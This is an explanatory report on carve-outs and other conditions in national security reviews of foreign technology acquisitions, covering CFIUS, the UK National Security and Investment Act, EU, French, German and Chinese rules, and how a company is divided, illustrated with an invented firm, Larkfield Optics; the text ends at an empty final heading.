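# Carve-outs in Foreign Investment Review of Technology Deals

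## What is a carve-out in a foreign investment review?

A carve-out is a condition or restructuring that takes named assets out of a foreign acquisition, so that the foreign buyer never owns them, while the rest of the deal goes ahead. The assets may be a business unit, patents, a site or data. Carve-outs come up in foreign investment reviews, in which a government examines a foreign purchase or stake for national security risks and can block it or set conditions.

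Even governments that want foreign investment review it, because an owner can read a company's designs, move its factories, choose its customers and hold its data. The United States does this through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body created in 1975. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) recounts that the committee did little more than observe in its first years. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2025) traces the concerns that led Congress to strengthen it. Congress wrote the review into law in 1988, largely over Japanese purchases of defence-related firms. It passed another law in 2007, after a firm from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy commercial operations at six US ports. In 2018, amid concern about Chinese state-backed buyers, it extended the review to some minority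 stakes and land purchases.

Linklaters' *Using Carve-Outs to Limit CFIUS Exposure* notes that more and more members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, have started or strengthened reviews of their own. In Britain a minister, the Secretary of State, decides whether to call in a deal for review. The American process has the most documentation, though, and most of the vocabulary comes from it.

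### From filing to decision

The Treasury chairs CFIUS. Its other regular members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative and the White House science office. The committee can review purchases that give a foreign person control of a US business, certain smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some real estate transactions.

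Filing is voluntary for most deals. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives two main exceptions: deals in which a foreign government takes a substantial interest in one of those sensitive companies, and deals for companies whose critical technology falls under export controls. Many companies file when they don't have to, because clearance gives them a "safe harbor", a near-guarantee that the government will not reopen the deal. The government can review an unreported deal, and force a sale, at any time.

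The parties can send in a declaration, a short form that CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice. For a notice, the timetable that CFIUS publishes runs as follows:

1. Treasury staff check that the notice is complete and send it to the member agencies. The clock starts on the next business day.
2. The agencies review the deal for up to 45 days. The parties have three business days to answer each follow-up question, unless staff grant more.
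3. If concerns remain, an investigation follows, for up to another 45 days. In extraordinary circumstances the Treasury can add 15 more.
4. If the committee refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to announce a decision.

Preparation and preliminary checks also take time. The law firm Dechert, in its *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), tells clients to expect a notice to add three and a half to five months to a deal.

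CFIUS can clear the deal outright or on conditions. The conditions are usually set in a mitigation agreement, a binding contract on security terms between the parties and the US government. Only the President can permanently prohibit a deal, and he must first find both that there is credible evidence the foreign buyer might act to impair national security and that he cannot adequately address the threat under other laws.

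Bargaining over conditions tends to happen late in a review. Parties withdrew 61 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of them. In most of these withdrawals, CFIUS had told the parties that their deal posed a risk, and they withdrew to gain time to consider CFIUS's conditions. A company that wants to save a deal by giving up its most sensitive part can offer to do so during this time.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

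Before it imposes conditions, CFIUS must carry out a risk-based analysis, backed by credible evidence, of threat, vulnerability and consequence, as defined in its regulations. Threat is "a function of the intent and capability of a foreign person" to impair US national security. Vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the US business leaves national security open to harm. Consequence is the potential effect on national security if the threat actor exploits the vulnerability.

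Larkfield Optics, an invented American company, illustrates the test. Its defence unit builds infrared sensors for military aircraft. Its commercial unit, which earns most of the company's money, builds cameras that detect faulty goods on factory lines. Both units use the same patent portfolio, which neither could easily do without. A foreign electronics group with close ties to a rival government offers to buy the whole company.

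CFIUS staff have published a risk matrix that sorts common concerns into eight categories, from critical infrastructure to proximity to government sites. Larkfield belongs under technology transfer. In that category, CFIUS describes the threat as a buyer with the intent and capability to allow unauthorized transfer of sensitive technology or know-how. The vulnerability is that the US business owns or develops such technology, including for military use, and the consequence is that the technology reaches foreign threat actors.

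Removing the defence unit from the sale reduces the vulnerability, because the business going to the foreign buyer now makes factory cameras, and little about factory cameras exposes national security. The consequence also shrinks, since by definition it depends on a vulnerability that someone can exploit. The threat stays the same, because the electronics group still has the same owners, ties and engineers.

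This explains both the appeal of a carve-out and its main weakness. CFIUS requires any mitigation to be "reasonably calculated to be effective", and to allow for verification and monitoring. A carve-out does well on that standard because it is easy to verify whether the buyer owns the sensor laboratory. But the threat is unchanged, so any sensitive matter left in the sold part is as exposed as before. Technology transfer includes know-how, and an engineer who moved from sensors to cameras two years ago would bring her knowledge of sensors to the buyer. The shared patents raise a different problem. The buyer can already read them because they are public, but owning them would give it the right to license and enforce them.

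### The carve-out and its alternatives

For Larkfield, a carve-out would mean that the foreign group buys the camera business, with a licence to use the patents for factory cameras, while the defence unit and the patents stay with the present owners or go to a buyer the government accepts. Dividing staff, sites and shared technology is harder than this suggests. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2022 lists "exclusion of certain sensitive U.S. assets from the transaction" among its examples of mitigation measures. The clearest case is a hotel deal. In 2016 the insurer Anbang agreed to buy 16 hotel properties from the investment firm Blackstone. CFIUS had one of them, the Hotel del Coronado, removed from the deal, and Anbang was free to buy the other 15.

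A full prohibition blocks the entire deal. Larkfield stays intact, its owners lose the offer, and the foreign group gets neither the sensors nor the harmless cameras. In 2017, President Trump blocked Canyon Bridge, an investment fund backed by Chinese government money, from buying the chip company Lattice Semiconductor. If the sensitive part of a company makes up nearly all of its value, a carve-out has much the same effect on the buyer as a prohibition, because it leaves little worth buying.

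Carve-outs and divestiture orders both leave the sensitive asset in other hands, but a divestiture order comes later, when the foreign buyer already holds the business or asset it must sell. Suppose the electronics group had closed its purchase of Larkfield without filing, and CFIUS came across the deal three years later. The President could order the group to sell the defence unit, or all of Larkfield, but by then the group's engineers might have spent three years with the sensor designs, and a sale would not remove what they had learned. Enforcement can also be slow. Suirui International bought the US company Jupiter Systems in 2020, the President ordered it to divest in 2025, and Kirkland & Ellis report that the Justice Department has had to sue to enforce the order.

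CFIUS distinguishes divestiture from the exclusion of assets in its 2022 list, where "divestiture by the foreign acquirer of all or part of the U.S. business" is a separate item. Its list for 2025 includes divestiture but not exclusion. This is weak evidence of any change, since both lists give only examples and the later one includes limits on transferring "assets". According to a 2022 footnote, parties may agree to sell an entire US business to avoid a referral to the President, and CFIUS usually records such a deal as withdrawn and abandoned. The mitigation figures therefore leave out some of the largest separations.

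With a ring-fence, the foreign investor owns the sensitive business but may not control it or see its technology. The electronics group would buy all of Larkfield and collect the profits from the sensors. A proxy holder or voting trustee acceptable to CFIUS would cast the group's votes in the defence unit, and the group's staff would have no access to the laboratory or the unpublished designs. The defence unit could hold the patents and license them to the camera unit. CFIUS says some agreements require the investor's role to be "completely passive".

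Some arrangements restrict the foreign shareholder less. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees companies that do classified work, uses one called a special security agreement. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, the shareholder keeps a seat on the board and a direct voice in running the business, but has no unauthorized access to classified information. Cleared US citizens on the board oversee security.

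Sellers like a ring-fence because the buyer can pay for the whole company. According to Linklaters, a carve-out usually lowers what the seller receives, unless the part removed was worth little or another buyer wants it. But a ring-fence depends on the buyer's good behaviour year after year. According to *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements*, US Assistant Attorney General Demers called trust the bedrock requirement for mitigation agreements: if the government does not trust a party to comply, it will probably not approve the deal. The electronics group has ties to a rival government, so this could rule out a ring-fence but still allow a carve-out, which requires less of the buyer because the buyer never holds the sensors.

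A ring-fence can also end in divestiture. Debevoise & Plimpton's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report in Context* (2025) describes a case where the parties to a mitigation agreement failed to ensure that sensitive assets moved properly into a protected subsidiary. The foreign acquirer agreed to pay an $18 million penalty and give up the subsidiary altogether.

A limit on investor rights shrinks the buyer's stake and leaves the company whole. The electronics group might drop its bid and take 8% of Larkfield in non-voting shares, with no board seat and no access to technical information. Larkfield would keep both units and the patents. CFIUS gives more weight to the rights that come with an investment than to the amount invested. A voting stake above 10%, or a board seat, can be enough for a finding of control, according to Wilson Sonsini. Cooley's *CFIUS Final Rule Leverages Export Control Principles*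 (2020) lists three rights, any of which can bring a non-controlling stake in a sensitive company under review: access to material nonpublic technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, and involvement in substantive decisions on matters such as the handling of sensitive personal data. An investor that gives up all of these may not have to file. It also gets very little say in the company, so this approach suits financial investors better than a company that wants Larkfield's cameras in its own product line.

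The last type is the pre-filing separation, in which the parties themselves arrange to sell or transfer sensitive assets before or during review. This is also a kind of carve-out, and Linklaters uses the word both for those the parties choose and for those CFIUS requires. For example, Larkfield's owners could sell the defence unit and the patents to an American fund in the spring and offer the camera business to the foreign group in the autumn. Canyon Bridge's next target, the British processor designer Imagination Technologies, took this path. It sold its American subsidiary MIPS to a US venture capital fund, and Canyon Bridge bought the rest. CFIUS had no jurisdiction over Canyon Bridge's purchase because it no longer included a US business.

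CFIUS could still examine the Larkfield purchase, because the camera unit is itself a US business, but it would find less to worry about. It could also ask whether the separation was real. The regulations let CFIUS review any transaction designed to "evade or circumvent" the law, and Linklaters distinguishes between avoidance and evasion, as in tax. Selling the sensor unit to an independent owner is avoidance, but selling it to a fund that quietly uses the electronics group's money, or that lets the group's engineers keep working in the laboratory, starts to look like evasion.

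CFIUS can review a deal even when the target has little presence in the United States. When the chipmaker Magnachip signed a merger with an affiliate of the Chinese investor Wise Road Capital, its factories and effective headquarters were in South Korea, it had closed its California office, and it said it had no employees, tangible assets or IT systems in the United States. CFIUS reviewed the merger anyway and threatened to ask the President to block it. Linklaters does not know whether Magnachip closed the office with the review in mind.

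### Other uses of the word

Deal lawyers use "carve-out" for several arrangements unrelated to security. In merger control, a deal may need approval from competition authorities in many countries, and the merging firms sometimes close everywhere except in one country that has not yet approved it. They run the business there separately until it does. The buyer expects to own that business within months, whereas in a security carve-out it never acquires the excluded part. Some competition authorities object to these temporary carve-outs and treat them as closing without permission.

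In legislation and regulation, a carve-out is an exemption and involves no transfer of assets. The United States has separate rules on outbound investment, meaning American money going into Chinese technology companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Treasury Department Releases Proposed Rule Significantly Expanding US Outbound Investment Restrictions* (2026) describes a proposal to remove the "carveouts" for certain AI activities from those rules.

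The term is used most loosely in foreign investment law itself. Linklaters counts the TikTok case as a carve-out because CFIUS singled out the app's American business for separate treatment. But the President's 2020 order was a divestiture order, because ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, already owned the business the government wanted it to give up. ByteDance had bought musical.ly, the company on which TikTok's American operations were built, in 2017.

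## What powers let a regulator clear only part of a deal, and how often are they used?

Most investment review laws do not mention carve-outs. A regulator who wants to clear only part of a deal usually relies on a general power to set conditions.

### The American power to set conditions

CFIUS gets this power from section 721(l)(3) of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. § 4565). The committee, or an agency acting for it, may "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" to mitigate a national security risk from a covered transaction. That wording is broad enough to allow a carve-out, though the section doesn't mention carve-outs. It covers "any party" to the deal, so CFIUS could require Larkfield's present owners to keep the sensor laboratory and require the electronics group not to hire its staff. CFIUS can also impose terms that the parties have not agreed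 to.

CFIUS can use this power only on a covered transaction, meaning a deal within its jurisdiction, and its jurisdiction usually depends on a US business being involved. Suppose Larkfield belonged to a German parent and the electronics group bought the parent. CFIUS could insist that Larkfield, or just its defence unit, stay out of the sale, but it would have no general say over the parent's laboratories in Munich, however sensitive they were. The risk must also arise from the deal. If Larkfield's network security was weak before the offer, CFIUS could not use the review to fix it unless the new owner would make the weakness more dangerous.

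The same section requires conditions to be effective, verifiable and open to monitoring. CFIUS weighs those points in deciding whether a condition resolves the deal's national security concerns, and it may not accept or impose one that does not.

A promise of good behaviour is much harder to verify than a carve-out. If the electronics group bought all of Larkfield and promised that its engineers would never discuss sensors with the defence unit, the promise might work, but officials could hardly monitor their conversations. The patent licence is somewhere in between in difficulty, because someone has to look inside the group's other products to check that it uses Larkfield's patents only for factory cameras.

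CFIUS can also impose conditions on how parties unwind a deal they abandon. If a deal has already closed, it can impose interim conditions until it or the President decides. Its agreements bind successors, so if the electronics group later sold the camera business, the next owner would inherit the limits on the patent licence. The committee must review its agreements periodically and end or amend those that a threat no longer justifies.

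The parties negotiate with CFIUS from a weak position. CFIUS can suspend a pending deal during its review and refer it to the President at any point. A company that refuses terms it considers excessive risks a presidential prohibition, which courts will not review on its merits. Challenges to other parts of the process must go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

### Britain

The equivalent instrument in the UK is a "final order" under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. To make one, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the deal creates a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate. An order can require people "to do, or not to do, particular things", appoint someone to run or supervise an activity, and forbid people to disclose the order's contents. The Act has no express provision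 for partial clearance, but a minister could use these powers to order it.

British law reaches further than American law in some respects. It applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones, and to purchases of assets such as source code and algorithms as well as companies (Scott 2026, *Economic Security and the NSIA 2021*). This matters for carve-outs because a sensitive unit that a regulator has removed from a deal may have to be sold to another buyer, and that sale may need its own review.

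Ministers rarely divide companies, although proportionality ought to favour partial clearance. If removing one laboratory would deal with the risk, a minister should find it hard to justify blocking the whole deal. Dechert describes British remedies as mostly "behavioral" rather than "structural", meaning that they control what a company does and leave its ownership alone. Typical examples are safeguards for information and commitments to keep certain industrial capabilities in the country. When an Indian conglomerate bought a stake in the telecoms company BT, the order required BT to set up a national security committee. When a Hong Kong company bought Investigo, a recruitment consultancy, it had to accept data protection requirements.

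The tougher orders that Scott describes all required divestiture, and none separated a sensitive part of the business from a harmless one. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with Chinese ownership, raised its stake in the Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh chip factory, from 14% to 100%. In 2022 the government ordered it to sell at least 86%, which undid the whole purchase. The investment company LetterOne had to sell the broadband provider Upp because LetterOne had Russian owners. An investment vehicle backed by Chinese state funds had to sell its stake in FTDI, which designs chips for USB connections.

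The buyers' court challenges show why it is better to settle the shape of a deal before it closes. LetterOne sought compensation for the difference between the price it got in a forced sale and what it considered fair market value. It lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal, and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear the case. The owners of FTDI also lost. The judge found the order's reasons "largely formulaic, uninformative" but upheld it because other documents showed what the reasons were. In early 2026 FTDI had still not been sold, and any buyer would know that the government was likely to examine its purchase too. With a carve-out agreed before closing, the foreign buyer never pays for the sensitive part, so it has no loss to sue over.

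### The European Union, France and Germany

The European Union leaves screening decisions to its member states, but it has revised the rules they must follow. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026), the European Parliament approved the new regulation on 19 May 2026, the Council adopted it on 8 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 26 June. It applies from 17 January 2028.

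Every member state will need a screening system, and foreign investment in certain companies will need prior approval. These include makers of military and dual-use goods, companies that research or produce listed semiconductor and quantum technologies, and those that research listed AI technologies. When a country finds that a deal is likely to harm security or public order, it can authorise the deal with mitigating measures, prohibit it, or order the parties to unwind it. It may prohibit a deal or order it unwound only if it cannot adequately address the harm by other means.

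That rule puts conditions ahead of blocks more explicitly than American law does. The regulation defines a mitigating measure as any condition that resolves the likely harm, so a carve-out qualifies. But none of its eight examples is the sale or exclusion of part of a company. They include changes to governance and voting rights, limits on access to sensitive technology, supply commitments, cybersecurity measures and a duty to store certain data in the EU. Most of these resemble the terms of a ring-fence. The list is not exhaustive, but it gives officials more guidance on ring-fences than on carve-outs.

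Carve-outs could also be difficult when a company operates in several countries. If Larkfield had one laboratory in France and another in Poland, each government would make its own decision. According to A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* (2026), substantial differences between countries will probably remain. The regulation requires the countries concerned to coordinate closely and, where appropriate, to discuss whether their decisions are compatible. The European Commission can suggest but not impose mitigating measures, and the country in charge must give its suggestions due consideration.

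France comes closer than most countries to writing carve-outs into law, because its rules let the economy minister approve a deal on condition that a sensitive activity is sold to a separate buyer. In Germany, the economy ministry can prohibit a purchase or issue orders to protect public order and security. The government used that power in October 2022, when the cabinet limited the Chinese shipping group Cosco to less than 25% of a Hamburg container terminal in which it had wanted 35%. This was a partial clearance but not a carve-out, because Cosco's smaller share still covered the whole terminal.

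### China

China's *Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment*, issued in December 2020, explicitly allow reviewers to approve an investment, prohibit it, or approve it with conditions if those conditions would remove the effect on national security and the parties accept them in writing. The measures do not specifically mention partial sales as a condition, so a carve-out would again come under a general power. If an investor has already completed a deal that the reviewers prohibit, it must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before the investment. Chinese regulators have gone as far as forcing the AI company Manus to separate from its buyer, Meta, after the deal was completed.

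### How often CFIUS sets conditions

CFIUS reviewed 347 deals in 2025, 207 of them through full notices and the rest through short declarations. It adopted mitigation measures or conditions for 25 of the notices, about 12%. In 15 of these, about 7% of all notices, the deal went ahead under a mitigation agreement, which is the kind of case this report mainly covers.

| What happened | Notices in 2025 |
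|---|---|
| CFIUS cleared the deal under a mitigation agreement | 15 |
| The parties abandoned the deal, and a Treasury letter set conditions until they had done so | 5 |
| The parties abandoned the deal, and an agreement covered the remaining risk | 2 |
| CFIUS imposed interim measures during its review | 2 |
| CFIUS and the parties negotiated interim measures while it assessed changes to the deal | 1 |

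The parties abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could not find measures that would resolve the risk, or because they would not accept the measures it proposed. The President issued orders against two more. Of the deals that reached a final outcome and could not go ahead unchanged, 15 went ahead on conditions and nine failed. These figures could change, because parties refiled 14 of the withdrawn notices in 2026 and some of those deals may still end in an agreement.

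The percentages also depend on whether one counts notices or deals, because a deal that the parties withdraw and refile counts as two notices. Leaving out the 37 notices that parties refiled within 2025 gives about 170 separate deals, and the share cleared under an agreement rises to about 9%. Refiling also changes the ranking by country. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most separate deals. Chinese buyers probably refile more often, which would fit with longer arguments over terms.

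Formal blocks are rare. Between 2016 and 2025, presidents made nine decisions, while parties filed 2,263 notices of covered transactions and withdrew 536 during the investigation stage, though many refiled. Most deals that fail do so because the parties walk away.

CFIUS does not count carve-outs separately, so none of this shows how often it uses them. A carve-out could be among the 15 mitigation agreements or missing from the mitigation figures altogether. CFIUS notes that parties sometimes withdraw a notice and file a new one because they have materially changed the terms of their deal. If Larkfield's owners took the defence unit out of the sale and filed again, CFIUS might clear the new deal without conditions, and the figures would show only a withdrawal and an ordinary clearance. If they separated the unit before first filing, the figures would not show the separation.

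Britain's public record has the same gap. The government made 17 final orders in the year to March 2025, up from five the year before, out of more than 1,000 deals it reviewed. But the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* states that the government has no duty to publish anything about a deal before it makes a final order. If the parties remove a sensitive unit themselves and the minister then clears the deal, the public may never learn of the change. The British and American rates are also hard to compare. About 90% of the British reviews followed a mandatory notification, so the total includes many routine deals that an American company would never have filed.

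### The America First Investment Policy

The White House's *America First Investment Policy*, a presidential memorandum of 21 February 2025, seems at first to favour carve-outs. Section 2(g) states that the administration will stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, which include China and Russia. It adds that agreements should generally consist of concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time, instead of "perpetual and expensive compliance obligations".

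A carve-out fits this description well. Larkfield could transfer its defence unit to an American buyer by a set date, and much of the work would then be over, whereas a ring-fence needs supervision for as long as the foreign owner stays. CFIUS therefore now seems likely to prefer one-time separations to permanent supervision.

The memorandum does not mention carve-outs, and many other actions also have an end date, such as moving data to American servers, replacing a foreign supplier or closing a product line. This weakens the inference. For Chinese investors, the rest of the policy points towards fewer deals of any kind. Section 2(f) calls for using every necessary legal instrument, including CFIUS, to restrict Chinese-affiliated investment in technology, critical infrastructure and other strategic sectors. If CFIUS will not supervise a Chinese buyer for years, it may be more likely to block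 the deal than to clear part of it. For investors from allied countries, only the general sentence about concrete actions applies, and the policy also promises them a faster process.

The memorandum is not a law, either, so it has to operate within existing statutes. Section 721 still allows any condition that meets the standard of effectiveness and verification. CFIUS's examples of measures from 2025 include many lasting duties, such as security committees, annual reports and government approval before foreign nationals visit, as well as supply commitments "for defined periods". CFIUS does not break the list down by date or by the investor's country, so readers cannot tell from the list whether agreements changed after February.

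The timing of the drop in mitigation agreements is the best reason to doubt that the policy has changed much so far. Roughly one notice in seven was cleared under a mitigation agreement in both 2022 and 2023. That share fell by about half in 2024, before the policy existed, and was about 7% in 2025, close to the 2024 level.

It is not clear why the share of notices that ended in a mitigation agreement fell. The number of notices dropped from 286 in 2022 to 209 in 2024, but that alone would not reduce the share. CFIUS opened an investigation into between 55% and 57% of notices in each year from 2022 to 2025, so by that measure it did not become less thorough. Perhaps the deals it reviewed were less risky, or perhaps it became less willing to bargain. Companies may also have learned to remove the sensitive parts of deals before they filed, in which case carve-outs may have become more common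 while mitigation agreements became rarer. The published figures are consistent with all three explanations.

### Partial clearance or a block

One argument for partial clearance is that blocking a whole deal can harm the parts of a company that aren't sensitive. Larkfield's camera factory, for example, would lose a buyer that might have invested in it and hired more people. If the sensitive work is a small part of a company, that is a large loss to accept for a risk that separating the work could remove.

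Blocking a deal also has a greater downside when the buyer comes from a friendly country. The White House policy aims to attract capital from allies, and refusing one of their companies outright works against that goal. In January 2025, after President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, the two companies' *Petition for Review* (2025) stressed that the buyer came from one of America's closest allies. A partial clearance lets a government reject the part of the deal that worries it and still welcome the investor.

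This argument is sensible but hard to test. CFIUS's annual report counts deals but does not estimate the capital or jobs that conditions preserve. The committee must also keep the parties' information confidential, so outsiders usually cannot find out what happened to a company after it accepted conditions.

The main argument against partial clearance is that the two halves of a company may need each other in ways that nobody sees during a review of a few months. Without the income from the camera unit, Larkfield's defence unit might not be able to pay for its research or keep engineers who used to work on both products. Partial clearance would then keep the sensors out of foreign hands but weaken the government's own supplier, whereas blocking the whole deal would keep Larkfield intact. Weakening the supplier would harm national security as well as the business, since the first factor on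 the statutory list for judging a deal is the domestic production that national defence needs.

Partial clearance also creates supervisory work. Seven federal agencies signed the 15 mitigation agreements for deals that CFIUS cleared in 2025, and CFIUS had 234 agreements and conditions to monitor at the end of the year. A clean carve-out adds less of this work than a ring-fence, but if the two parts of the business still share patents, software or staff, someone has to check that the sharing stays within its limits.

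The last objection is that a government able to approve a deal on almost any condition can make political demands that have little to do with security. As safeguards, CFIUS must base its conditions on a risk analysis, and agencies that disagree with a recommendation must explain why in writing. But the negotiations are confidential, and courts cannot review the President's final decision. Nippon Steel and US Steel alleged in their petition that the President and CFIUS had corrupted the review to serve his political agenda, but no court made that finding. In June 2025 President Trump let the purchase go ahead with a "golden share", which gives the US government a veto over decisions such as moving the company's headquarters.

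The golden share is nearly the opposite of a carve-out. It leaves the deal whole and gives the government a lasting role in the company, so there is more to bargain over in later years. A carve-out gives officials fewer chances to bargain, because the government has less reason to stay involved once the sensitive unit has a new owner. But officials still have to decide which buyer is acceptable, and they can show favouritism in that decision too.

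## How is a company divided into the part that is sold and the part that is kept?

Before officials can approve an owner for Larkfield's defence unit, someone has to determine what the unit includes. The accounts may show two units, but the sensor engineers use the camera factory's test chamber, both products run on some of the same code, and one legal department handles all the contracts. Someone has to decide where each shared resource will go and when the sharing will end.

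Competition authorities have published far more about dividing companies than security reviewers have. They often allow a merger on condition that the merged company sells part of itself, and some review how the sale turned out years later. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses "carve-out" for sales in which the part being sold was never a separate business, which makes them harder than selling a whole subsidiary. Aldwych Partners and NOCON's *Merger Remedies Evaluation* (2023), which the two advisory firms wrote for the CMA, covers five British mergers. The CMA required a carve-out in four of them, and in the fifth it rejected one and ordered the sale of a whole business.

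### The assets and what they depend on

The parties first list whatever made the deal sensitive. For Larkfield, that means the sensor laboratory, the unpublished designs, the patents, the military contracts and the people who understand how the sensors work. They then ask what each item needs to keep working, and what those things need in turn. The laboratory depends on the test chamber, and the chamber depends on a technician who spends three days a week testing cameras.

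They also have to trace how each part depends on the other. If the sensor team depends on the camera factory, the defence unit may struggle after the split. If the factory depends on the sensor team, its foreign owner will have a legitimate reason to keep contacting people who know secrets.

It is often difficult to divide a company because a newly assembled package usually has no accounts of its own. In one of the British cases, the pest control company Rentokil had to sell the national customers of MPCL, a rival it had bought. The buyer could not get the cost of serving those customers out of MPCL's software, so it used the average for all customers. National customers cost more than average to serve, so the buyer overestimated the profits.

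In a security review, the gap is more likely to concern who has seen which technical information. If Larkfield has no log of which camera engineers opened the sensor designs, nobody can say how much knowledge the foreign group would acquire along with the staff.

### The boundary

The military contracts clearly belong on one side and the factory cameras on the other. Shared assets cause most of the difficulty. The parties can give a shared asset to one side, copy it, split it, or let both sides use it temporarily.

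Splitting a company usually makes it less efficient. When Rentokil bought Cannon, which services washrooms, it had to sell a package of Cannon's national customers and the vans and staff that served them. The same vans had served local customers, whom Rentokil was allowed to keep. With fewer stops on each route, the package lost money, even after Rentokil added many local and regional contracts to it. Rentokil, by contrast, could add the customers it kept to its existing rounds. Larkfield's defence unit could have the same problem as Cannon's buyer if it has to pay for a test chamber that stands idle half the week.

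Aldwych Partners and NOCON suggest larger safety margins when a regulator decides how much to put into such a package. For Larkfield, the equivalent is to put doubtful items with the defence unit. The chamber goes to the defence unit even if the camera factory uses it more, because the factory can buy another. But if too much goes to the defence unit, the foreign buyer will no longer want the camera business.

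The parties know the company much better than officials do, which gives them influence over the boundary. The CMA has tried setting a framework and letting the parties negotiate the details, setting a minimum package and letting the parties agree any extras, and ordering the seller to offer certain assets. The evaluators thought the last approach might work least well, because a seller can ask for terms that no buyer will accept. Electro Rent, which rents out electronic test equipment, had to offer its buyer a brand name and access to its worldwide stock, and the two sides never agreed terms for either. In a security review, the seller wants the deal to close and the foreign buyer wants the technology, so both have reason to describe a borderline asset as harmless. Officials are safer working from a full inventory than from the parties' list of sensitive items.

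It also matters which part keeps the original legal company, because a contract generally belongs to the company that signed it. If Larkfield moves its camera business into a new company and sells that company to the foreign group, the military contracts stay where they are, along with the old email archive and servers. If it instead moves its defence unit into a new company and sells the original one, the military contracts have to move too. The evaluators call this second arrangement a "reverse carve-out". In the MPCL sale, which worked this way, the buyer took over the original company, and Rentokil needed consent only from the customers it wanted to keep. Some of those customers soon switched to the buyer because they saw it as MPCL's successor.

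### The owner of the excluded part

Larkfield's current owners could keep the defence unit, or sell it to its managers, a fund or another sensor company. The CMA expects a buyer to be independent of the merging parties, capable of running the business and committed to it. A security reviewer would also want to know who finances the buyer and whether the buyer can protect secrets.

These requirements can conflict. A fund with no other sensor business would be independent, but it could not replace the camera unit's income or share overheads as that unit did. An American sensor maker could, but if it is Larkfield's main rival for military contracts, the government would lose a competing supplier.

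Sellers do not always look for the strongest buyer. Rentokil proposed selling the Cannon package to a financial investor with no washroom experience, and the CMA rejected that buyer twice. Electro Rent chose a buyer focused on Britain over one trying to build a business across Europe. The evaluators suspect that sellers prefer weak buyers, though they accept that each example may have another explanation. Larkfield's owners have less reason to prefer a weak buyer, since they will not compete with the sensor business afterwards. They may still favour whoever can sign fastest, because the camera sale depends on the sensor sale.

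One protection is to require an upfront buyer for the excluded part, whom the regulator approves before it lets the main deal go ahead. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition agency, began to require upfront buyers more often after a 1999 study, partly to make sure that somebody wanted packages smaller than a whole business (FTC, 2017). The CMA sometimes also sets a fallback, such as the sale of an entire company if no suitable buyer appears. The evaluators doubt that fallbacks help much, because almost any package will attract a buyer at some price. A foreign investment reviewer already has a stronger fallback, because it can refuse to clear the deal until the excluded part has an acceptable owner.

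### Holding the businesses separate

The safest order is to transfer the defence unit before closing the camera sale, so that the foreign group never owns the sensors. If the sale has already closed, someone independent has to run the defence unit until it has a new owner. CFIUS's examples of conditions for 2025 include measures to address risk until a divestiture is complete.

The unit can also deteriorate before the transfer, because engineers who hear that their laboratory is for sale start looking for other jobs and customers start looking for other suppliers. Larkfield might pay key staff to stay until then.

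Due diligence, the inspection a buyer makes before it commits, is another weak point, because a bidder that reads the sensor files keeps what it learned even if it does not buy. The foreign group will want to examine the camera software, which shares code with the sensors. Companies often let a small team of outside advisers see sensitive files and report only their conclusions. Competition authorities worry instead that buyers see too little to know what they are getting.

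### How each kind of asset moves

Companies transfer sites by deed or lease and equipment by sale. Neighbouring sites may still share a gate, a power supply or network cables afterwards, and people in one building can see who visits the other. Equipment can also hold information. The test chamber's controller may store the settings for every sensor it has tested, so if the chamber went to the camera factory, somebody would have to wipe the controller first.

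A company transfers a patent by written assignment, which the new owner records at the patent office. Ownership changes completely, but the other part of the company may need a licence to keep making its products. Trade secrets have no register. Larkfield can hand over the design files and remove them from the camera unit's computers, but people who have learned the secrets will still know them.

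Source code and AI model weights are easy to copy, so giving them to one half of a company does not take them away from the other. Larkfield's engineers have to separate the sensor modules from the general image-processing code and give the camera business a version without the modules. That version needs to be a fresh copy with no history, since most development systems keep earlier versions, which would still contain the modules. Even then, the two halves will have much of their code in common, and a security flaw that one of them finds will probably exist in the other's product.

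Data also moves by copying. Customer records are fairly easy to divide, but a collection of test images may mix factory parts with military targets, and someone has to sort them. Backups often hold data from both parts of the company long after the live systems have been separated.

Staff can refuse to move to the new owner. In the United States, the new owner makes job offers and some people turn them down. In Britain and the European Union, employees generally transfer with the part of the business they work in, though they can object. Former colleagues can still contact each other after the split.

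A company usually needs a customer's consent to transfer their contract to a buyer. In the Cannon case, the sale affected 8,000 to 10,000 customers, and almost all of them agreed without difficulty, probably because they cared little about who serviced their washrooms. But the CMA rejected a similar plan from the cleaning products company Ecolab, partly because food manufacturers cared a great deal about who supplied their cleaning chemicals and might have refused to move or soon gone back.

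US government contracts generally cannot move to a different company unless the government recognises the new contractor in a novation agreement. This is not usually necessary if only the contracting company's owner changes, which is another reason to leave the military contracts in the original Larkfield company. For classified work, however, the government must still accept the new owner. The sold and kept parts often continue to share suppliers. For example, Larkfield's sensors might use lenses from the camera factory, and the military may take years to approve another source.

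### The remaining links

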